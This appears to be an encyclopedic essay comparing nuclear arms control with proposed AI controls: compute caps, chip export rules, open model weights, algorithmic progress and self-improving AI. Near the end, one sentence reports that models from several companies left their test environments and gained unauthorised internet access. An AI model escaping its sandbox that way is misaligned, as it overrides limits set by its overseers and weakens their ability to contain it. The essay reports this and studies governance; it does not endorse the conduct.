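# Nuclear weapons control as a model for AI control, and where the comparison breaks down

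## What nuclear control does, and which parts have been proposed for AI

Nuclear control is the body of treaties, inspections, export restrictions and guarded facilities through which governments try to limit nuclear weapons and keep more states from building them. Its best-known institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The system relies on every nuclear weapon containing uranium or plutonium of a kind that is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. Since 2023, AI developers, officials and academics have proposed controls on advanced artificial intelligence that copy parts of this system. Some proposals would ration the ingredients of AI development, while others would send in inspectors or threaten anyone whose development goes too far. Whether these controls can work for AI depends on why they worked for nuclear weapons, so this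 section starts with the physics.

### Fission, k and critical mass

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. Others escape through the surface of the metal or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes after accounting for these losses.

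If 1,000 fissions occur in a piece of uranium where k is 0.9, they cause 900 more, those cause 810, and the total approaches 10,000. Whenever k is below 1, each starting fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions, including itself. At exactly 1 the reaction holds steady, which is how a power reactor runs. Above 1 it grows by a factor of k in every generation, so one fission becomes k^n after n generations. With k at 2, the eightieth generation contains about 1.2 × 10^24 fissions, nearly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235, and in a bomb eighty generations take less than a millionth of a second. Two lumps of metal with k at 0.99 and 1.01 would look the same, but a reaction would fade out in the first and grow in the second until the heat drove the metal apart.

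Critical mass is the amount of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) at which k reaches 1 for a given shape, density and surroundings. Neutrons leak out through the surface, and a larger lump loses a smaller share of them because it has less surface for its volume. A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 becomes critical at roughly 50 kilograms, and one of plutonium-239 at roughly 10. Surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons back into it can cut these masses by half or more, and compressing the metal to twice its density cuts them to a quarter. Bomb designers keep the material below critical mass until the moment of use, then drive pieces of it together or compress it with explosives. Critical mass therefore depends on the arrangement, but physicists in any country will calculate the same value for a given one.

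Designing a crude bomb is easier than obtaining the material for it. Only about seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Almost all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so a state that wants bomb-grade uranium usually has to enrich it by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges until the share of uranium-235 reaches about 90 per cent. The other route is to run a reactor, which turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, and then reprocess the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract the plutonium chemically. Few states have had the means to do either on an industrial scale (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). An inspectorate that knew where all the enriched uranium and plutonium was would know, in principle, who could build a bomb.

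### Checking inside a state and checking between states

Nuclear specialists separate two kinds of checking that AI writers often treat as one. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an essay by nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon, makes this distinction.

Under safeguards, the IAEA checks inside a state that the civilian nuclear programme is what the government says it is. Its central task is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", its term for the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency needs access to do this and cannot force a state to grant it. It has not been inside key Iranian facilities since the twelve-day war of June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and in November 2026 it was still asking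 Iran for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back.

In arms control verification, states that have agreed on a limit, such as a number of missiles or a ban on tests, each judge whether the others are complying. The methods vary. The INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles, had extremely intrusive checks. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests from a distance.

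IAEA safeguards were never meant to limit the American or Soviet arsenals. Panda observes that AI writers usually borrow the IAEA model for checks on how the computers inside one country train and run AI models. An agreement between the United States and China to hold back their most advanced AI would be arms control, and would need a negotiated text that both governments preferred to having none. "An IAEA for AI" is therefore the wrong model for dealing with a race between the two countries. Technology has sometimes limited what nuclear inspectors could check, but according to Panda the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international.

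### What would stand in for uranium

Applying nuclear controls to AI requires something to take the place of fissile material. The usual candidate is compute, which means both the number of calculations used to train or run a model and the chips that perform them. Training is the long and expensive process that sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by exposing it to data. The weights fit in a file that, unlike a bomb, can be easily copied, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases weights openly, very little can stop their spread, and that users can cheaply remove the built-in restrictions by "fine-tuning", a further round of training on a small amount of new data.

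Here, a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) instead uses a definition from earlier work, under which a frontier model is a highly capable model that could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A rule based on the first definition would stop covering last year's model as soon as better ones appeared, although that model would be as dangerous as before. A rule based on the second would still cover it, but somebody would have to establish the danger.

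A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. It resembles a critical mass in that something is supposed to change when a model crosses it, but people choose the threshold and can choose it badly.

### How the comparison entered AI policy

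Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology as early as 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Specific proposals followed in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a technology. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, notes his testimony in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post Altman published with two OpenAI colleagues, called for a similar international body, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which differs from the IAEA in that it licenses American nuclear plants and works to prevent accidents at home.

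Also in 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement compares the size of these dangers and contains no claim about how to control any of them, although people cite it as support for nuclear-style control.

People who want to speed up AI development also use the nuclear analogy, so using it does not by itself show that someone wants restraint. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US try to reach advanced AI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A few months later the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons,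 2026).

### What the research literature borrows

Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, has made the fullest survey of the academic literature. She ran keyword searches in two large citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. That left 43, which she sorted by the problem they address.

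The first group covers the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, and often returns to the subject of secrecy. Toby Ord, for example, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind even if the developers had wartime security.

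A second group deals with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" borrows from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict supplies to outsiders. Several works in this group treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

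International institutions and agreements form the third area, and the IAEA is the model mentioned most often. Hatz finds the most doubt about this area. Most of the analyses she read stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster than institutions do, that private companies lead the work, and that governments don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker partly disagrees, arguing that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been if negotiators build the agreement around hardware and engineers start developing the methods early.

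The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, is the most hopeful, and it is modelled more on the nuclear power industry than on weapons control. Proposals include requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set level before they proceed, requiring them to report incidents, and applying liability rules like those that cover reactor operators. These measures assume a known, licensed operator within reach of a court, so they suit a large AI company in its home country fairly well but hardly suit a foreign military programme.

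### Do the differences make the comparison useless?

Critics often dismiss nuclear-inspired proposals because the two technologies differ so much. Hatz replies that this objection overlooks most uses of the comparison. In the works she reviewed, people also use it to find vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, to anticipate what will fail, and to widen the range of options that others are prepared to discuss. She argues that these uses don't require the technologies to be as similar as copying a policy would.

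The case for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is strongest on vocabulary. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* takes two models from Cold War game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. Players who meet repeatedly can still settle into a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did. In Chicken, two drivers race at each other, and disaster comes if neither swerves. Kluth thinks the AI race looks more like Chicken because he sees nothing stable in it. His view is open to doubt, but the nuclear models make clear what difference he sees between the two races.

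Nuclear terms can bring assumptions with them, however. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that uncritically equating AI with nuclear attack repeats the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. Using the term "critical mass" for AI likewise assumes that there is a point at which AI's behaviour changes sharply.

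Warnings from nuclear history depend on similarity more than Hatz allows, because each applies to AI only if the cause of the old failure is also present, whatever else differs. Ord's lesson about secrecy carries over only if AI ideas leak for the same reasons atomic ones did. The failed Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a lesson for AI only if rivals would again suspect the leading country of locking in its lead. Hatz also sees value in discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is useful to know, though often one could have learned it by looking at AI alone.

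The nuclear comparison can widen the options considered for AI, since proposals from the 1940s for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities make bold ideas for AI sound less eccentric. Those proposals offer little evidence that the ideas would succeed. The comparison can also narrow the options if it dominates, and Gibbons reports that it has prevailed over at least fifty others. Klyman and Piliero want policymakers to study aviation, biosecurity, outer space and cyberspace as well, where states have sometimes agreed on conduct without being able to restrict the technology.

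The way Hatz chose her works also limits what her review can show. Her criteria would probably have excluded a paper that examined the nuclear precedent, found nothing useful in it and recommended nothing. The review therefore shows how people who find the analogy worthwhile use it, but cannot show that it improved their advice. I think a narrower claim would still be sound, namely that a difference between nuclear weapons and AI counts against a borrowed idea when the idea depends on the feature that differs.

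Critics who contrast AI with nuclear technology sometimes make the nuclear record look tidier than it was. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that states drew it by negotiation. Both have a point. Governments did have to negotiate how far a country could enrich its uranium, but enrichment is a percentage that instruments can measure, and AI negotiators have not yet agreed on a comparable quantity.

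Practitioners have reached a similar middle position. More than sixty people from national security, the nuclear field and AI policy met in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' report of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes the analogy as "informative and incomplete". Participants wanted international engagement on AI but doubted that models based on the IAEA would apply. The report's policy options include gradually building norms and confidence between states instead of copying the nuclear system.

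### Questions to put to a borrowed control

Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the count is useful because no bomb works without one or the other. A proposal to control AI by counting chips, model files, or people with the right knowledge needs evidence that dangerous AI depends on them to a comparable degree.

Nuclear control also uses limits. Physics fixes the critical mass of a given arrangement of material, and officials derived the IAEA's significant quantity, a rule of thumb, with that physics in mind. An AI limit may have no such physical basis, in which case it matters who chose the number and what they expect to happen if it is exceeded. It also matters whether anyone can measure how close a system is to the limit, because an operator can't stop in time if the limit can be detected only after it is crossed.

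Warning time is the interval between detecting a breach and the harm it makes possible. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, which takes from days to about a year depending on the form of the material. Other governments can use that time to respond. If someone stole a model's weights, the warning time could be far shorter.

The last question is who agrees to the control and what they get in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, was a bargain between governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than creating an international framework. On that view, a proposal for AI control first has to explain the agreement between a government and its own companies.

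## Choosing what to count: chips, model weights or know-how

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about which part of AI corresponds to uranium. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be used in weapons, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Most of the non-proliferation proposals in Hatz's survey focus on chips. Other people would guard research findings or track the specialists who know how to train the largest models.

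A good thing to count is scarce, hard to copy and essential to the dangerous technology. Outsiders can see where it is, and governments can restrict its dangerous uses without stopping ordinary ones. Fissile material meets these conditions well, though not perfectly.

### Why counting works for uranium and plutonium

Uranium ore is common. Mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes of uranium a year, and about six tonnes is enough to produce highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Enrichment and reprocessing capacity is scarce, so export controls and inspections concentrate there.

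Fissile material cannot be copied, so a state that has made 25 kilograms has to do all the work again to get 25 more. Stocks also remain worth counting, since half of any plutonium-239 is left after 24,000 years. For uranium, the enrichment level separates most peaceful uses from bombs. Power reactors usually run on fuel with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon uses about 90 per cent. The gap in work is smaller than the gap in percentages, because reaching reactor grade already takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

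The weakest point of counting is that inspectors can count only what they can see. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites and accurately counting what it showed them.

Fissile material is also indispensable, because nobody can build a bomb without it, however much they know. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few newly qualified physicists, none of whom had worked on weapons, to design a bomb from published literature. The laboratory judged their design workable, so the knowledge needed to design a bomb was already public.

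### Weights, algorithms and people

The table compares fissile material with the AI inputs that people have proposed to control.

| | Scarce? | Visible to outsiders? | Easy to copy? | Can governments restrict it and spare ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, after enrichment or reprocessing | Declared stocks, yes; a small secret plant may escape notice | No | Largely, because reactor fuel falls far short of bomb grade |
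| Advanced chips | Yes, while few firms can make them | Large clusters, yes; small ones hardly | No, copying takes a factory | With difficulty, because the same chip does both jobs |
| Model weights | Only until the developer releases or loses them | No | Yes, exactly and within hours | With difficulty, because the same file does both jobs |
| Algorithms | Rarely, because researchers publish most of them | No | Yes | Hardly |
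| Skilled people | Yes | Partly | Slowly, by teaching | Only by limiting where people may work |

Model weights are hard to count because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an inexpensive disk. An inspector who found one copy would not learn how many others existed. Counting weights still has some appeal because they are closest to the danger and few organisations can produce a frontier model. While the file stays on the developer's servers, there may be only a handful of copies to guard. The risk of theft is one reason people propose isolating frontier models from networks.

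Unlike plutonium, a model can also be partly copied by a rival who has no access to the file. In distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. According to Japan Today's *Anthropic opens most powerful AI model to public with safeguards*, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to extract its technology this way and arranged for queries of that type to go to a weaker model.

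Algorithms, the methods for building and training models, are even worse candidates. A valuable improvement may be a few lines of code that a researcher can remember and take to the next employer. Before the bomb existed, Leó Szilárd urged fellow physicists to withhold their results on fission, and Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace which found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Other historians in the survey argue that secrecy also damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

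Skilled people are scarce and take time to train. Governments monitored weapons scientists, and after the Soviet collapse they paid some of them to stay in civilian work. An AI equivalent would have to track people who move freely between firms, universities and countries, and whose work is almost all lawful. It would also become less effective if AI systems did more of the research. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, described AI as already contributing more and more to its own improvement.

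### Why chips come closest

That leaves chips, and there is a serious case for counting them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, argues that compute has four useful properties: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, officials can quantify it, and very few companies produce it.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The American company Nvidia holds a similar position in chip design, as AI Frontiers notes while arguing against nuclear-style control. A country may be able to mine its own uranium, but it depends on these few companies for advanced chips.

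Large clusters are also hard to hide. California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of that size needs about 32,000 chips. A chip of this class draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. Such a site needs a grid connection, a cooling plant and a large order from one of very few suppliers, all of which leave records.

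Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat high-end chips much like fissile material, licensing exports and tracking where the chips are. They also want model weights to be secured. These controls are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is an easier task than stopping China would be. The strategy relies on threats of sabotage to restrain a rival great power. Belfield goes further, proposing a regime modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips. Hatz reports that critics of such clubs object that they entrench a division between states that have the technology and states that don't, which is also an old complaint about the nuclear treaty.

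Sastry and colleagues treat the comparison between compute and uranium as partial. They also say that compute control has limits, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, ordinary consumer chips keep improving, and some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute. They want governments to leave small-scale computing alone and review the controls regularly.

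Chips have no equivalent of uranium enrichment levels. The same chip can train a dangerous model, serve a hospital or recommend films, and no instrument can detect from the chip which of these it has been doing. The United States tried to create a lower grade of chip. Its export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, on the reasoning that training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections. By the time V3 came out in December 2024, the United States had already closed the loophole by dropping the connection test.

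Any count also needs a definition of the thing counted. Panda and McKeon call the definitions and mechanics of verification "really annoying (and critical)" (Panda). Officials can always count plutonium in kilograms, but a newer chip may do several times the work of an older one, so they must count chips in units of performance and keep adjusting the line between an AI chip and a good gaming card.

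Smuggling is another problem. The critics in AI Frontiers point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The wide range suggests how hard smuggled chips are to count. Even the low end would be a third of the cluster in the example above, and the middle figure would fill four such clusters. By contrast, police seizures of stolen weapons-usable uranium and plutonium mostly involve grams.

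### Two proposals for a cap

If governments can count compute, they can limit it. Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He proposes limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. On the assumptions above, the training limit corresponds to about 320,000 chips working for 90 days, and the running limit to 250,000 chips working at once.

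Aguirre wants the second limit because a trained model can be dangerous through speed as well as ability. This limit has become more important because developers now get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. He would enforce both limits by law and through security features in the chips, like those in phones. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the hardware. He would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove negligence.

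In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, published a much stricter draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored facility.

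An H100 sustains roughly the 4 × 10^14 operations a second used above, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the forbidden size. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need at least that long. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The draft would let people keep using existing models but would forbid anyone to train a new one on that scale. Aguirre's cap, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, would leave room for runs well beyond GPT-4.

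### What better algorithms do to a cap

A cap limits the number of operations, but the danger comes from what they produce, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. A 10^26-operation run today needs 32,000 chips for 90 days. The next table shows how many of the same chips would be needed in the future to get the same result in 90 days, at three rates of improvement.

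| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Power needed after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 18,000 | 9,800 | 5,400 | 7.6 megawatts |
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 6-fold | 5,400 | 890 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

If the number of chips needed falls to a third each year, the site that drew as much power as a town could be replaced after three years by one that would fit in an ordinary commercial building. If it falls to a sixth each year, a room with 150 chips would be enough after the same period.

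The best-known estimate of the rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold improvement a year. Their 95 per cent range ran from five to fourteen months, or from about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Sixfold is therefore a pessimistic case, just past the fast end of their range. Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025.

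A comparison of two actual models gives a rate near the middle of the range. DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, 21 months after GPT-4 appeared, with about a sixth of the estimated training compute. That implies the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, or somewhat faster if V3 was the better model. This is only one comparison, and both compute figures are uncertain.

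The estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for a published estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By testing the main innovations in small experiments and adding others from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rate. This favors a low cap like MIRI's and makes little difference to a high one like Aguirre's.

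Ho's team measured gains only in the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied later improvements, such as further training on chosen examples or access to tools, and found that a single one often helped as much as using five times the original training compute. Most used less than one per cent of that compute, so they would add little to the total counted under a cap on training operations.

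Bomb designers also learned to use less material. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified the fact that 4 kilograms is enough. Some independent physicists think a skilled designer could use much less. But these reductions come from better compression and neutron reflection, and physics limits both. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute an AI system needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that any minimum is very low.

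A government could lower the cap, but to hold the achievable result steady against threefold yearly progress, it would have to cut a limit of 10^27 to about 4 × 10^25 after three years. Models that were legal when trained would then be far above the limit, and the rules would cover more and more ordinary businesses. MIRI's lower limit has the same problem. If small runs also improved threefold a year, the 16 chips that once needed five years to reach the forbidden level could, three years later, produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

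A cap on compute might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates the computing power used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading models. Half of them would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. That is why MIRI's draft, the strictest compute proposal, also prohibits research towards superintelligence. It therefore has to police know-how, which nuclear control mostly didn't restrict.

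### Public release

Rules on chips apply before a model exists. After that, a government's options depend on where the weights are. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Officials lifted the curbs after the company put safeguards in place. The order controlled the models themselves, and it worked at once because customers reach them through servers that Anthropic can switch off.

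An open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, has no such switch. In May 2026 the Canadian company Cohere published the weights of Command A+, its most powerful model, for developers to use and modify for free. According to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*, 41 per cent of the AI models downloaded the previous year came from China. Anthropic has never published the weights of a flagship model, and OpenAI has done so for only a few.

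Releasing a model's weights lets recipients run it without the expense of training, so a cap on training compute does not stop them from using it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while one or two servers with eight chips each can run many of the large open models.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at roughly a year in late 2024 and at about three months on average in late 2025, using a broader set of tests the second time. In July 2026 a columnist in DT Next's *Risk and reward* thought that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, might come close to the best American models, and reported that it would be open like its predecessors. These comparisons count only models that the public can use. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos line in April 2026 and released a version to the public, with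 restrictions, in June, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than the best one on sale. Even so, a lag of three months to a year is far shorter than the delay that chip controls might cause.

Christopher LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Ankit Panda center their objection in *Foreign Affairs* on the public release of model weights. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Two near-counterparts support their point. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the bomb, but readers still lacked the plutonium. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States exported highly enriched uranium as fuel for research reactors, and it was later able to recover tonnes of it because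 each shipment had a known size and destination. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and the people who hold them can make them more capable.

The columnist in DT Next argues that Americans treat frontier models like warheads, while the Chinese treat theirs like reactors, to share and sell for influence. He acknowledges that Chinese firms have an obvious commercial reason to give away models that trail their rivals'. If one government sees models as reactors and another sees them as bombs, the first will not sign an agreement to count them, whatever the motive for sharing them. And once weights have been released, a restriction in one country protects nobody.

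### What the nuclear record can lend

Besides pointing to differences such as AI's private developers and the difficulty of tracking its components, LaRoche and Panda doubt that nuclear control worked as well as people who want to copy it for AI assume. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. In Minval Politika's translation, LaRoche and Panda attribute the restraint in most cases to causes other than the treaty and its inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and the threat of losing military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. The treaty and its inspectors could do little where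 a government was determined and could bear the pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

This history weakens the claim that counting kilograms of fissile material kept the number of nuclear states at nine, though it doesn't show that counting was useless. American officials could press Taiwan because they knew what it was building, and programmes like Sweden's are expensive partly because the material is so hard to make. Scarcity made restraint easier, but restraint also depended on politics. An AI regime would need the same political help, and it would be counting an input that gets less scarce every year.

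LaRoche and Panda also think AI has had no event like Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. Recent disclosures that models from several companies had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet alarmed Washington, but the incidents caused no large-scale damage and remain remote from most people's lives.

### Control that only delays

The critics who wrote in AI Frontiers in June 2025 reject the nuclear framework altogether, on three grounds. They argue first that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose most common uses will be commercial, whereas the most important political use of fission is in weapons. They concede that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that training more physicists might too, and that nobody regulates doctorates as arms.

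Their second argument is that the nuclear regime is an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips don't meet that condition because smugglers move them, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms can replace them. If open models that follow closely behind the leaders are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, buyers will not need large stocks of controlled chips. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) article makes the related point that AI development already spans tens of firms and countries.

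The critics' last argument concerns strategic value. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude one transforms its position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. The critics accept that superintelligence might be an exception, giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

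The objection about inputs is correct that nobody can withhold chips for decades the way governments have withheld plutonium. Supporters of compute control can reply that it only needs to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and show governments where they are likely to appear first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that better algorithms let more people reach a given capability but also let the developers with the most compute go further, so those developers usually reach a dangerous capability first. Governments that watch the largest clusters then have some time to prepare before others reach the same capability.

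The length of that time follows from the earlier arithmetic. If inspectors can find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips and a leading developer discovers something dangerous with a 10^26 run, a hidden group with 1,000 chips could repeat the result in 90 days after about three years at threefold progress a year. At sixfold it would take two years, and at the slow end of Epoch's range nearly six. That is useful time for developing a vaccine or repairing software. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the leading developer doesn't publish its weights, that nobody steals or distils them, and that the hidden group doesn't buy better chips. The AI Frontiers critics accept that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, but they object to people who expect that lead to last.

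Nuclear controls can keep a state from having a bomb for a year, but once it gets one, they have failed entirely. If the value of AI instead increases gradually, a leaky control can still do some good, because a rival with fewer chips gets less of that value. But gradual value also means there is no natural place to set a limit, whether at 10^24 operations or at 10^27.

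## Setting the limit: whether AI has a critical mass

If AI becomes more useful and more dangerous gradually, regulators have to choose where to set a limit. The choice would be easier if AI had a counterpart to critical mass, because regulators could keep developers below the point where AI's behaviour changes. People who expect such a point usually expect it to come from a self-improvement loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research. On this view, the critical capability is the level at which the loop becomes self-sustaining.

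### From Turing's pile to Fermi's

The British mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear reactors as early as 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a reactor from outside. In a reactor below critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a larger one it can grow until it destroys the reactor. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical and produced less than one idea for each idea they received, while a few were supercritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

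At about the same time, John von Neumann, another founder of computing, was studying how a machine might build a copy of itself. He thought a machine had to reach a "critical size" of complexity to do so, though according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he never defined this threshold clearly. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, gave the idea its modern form in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

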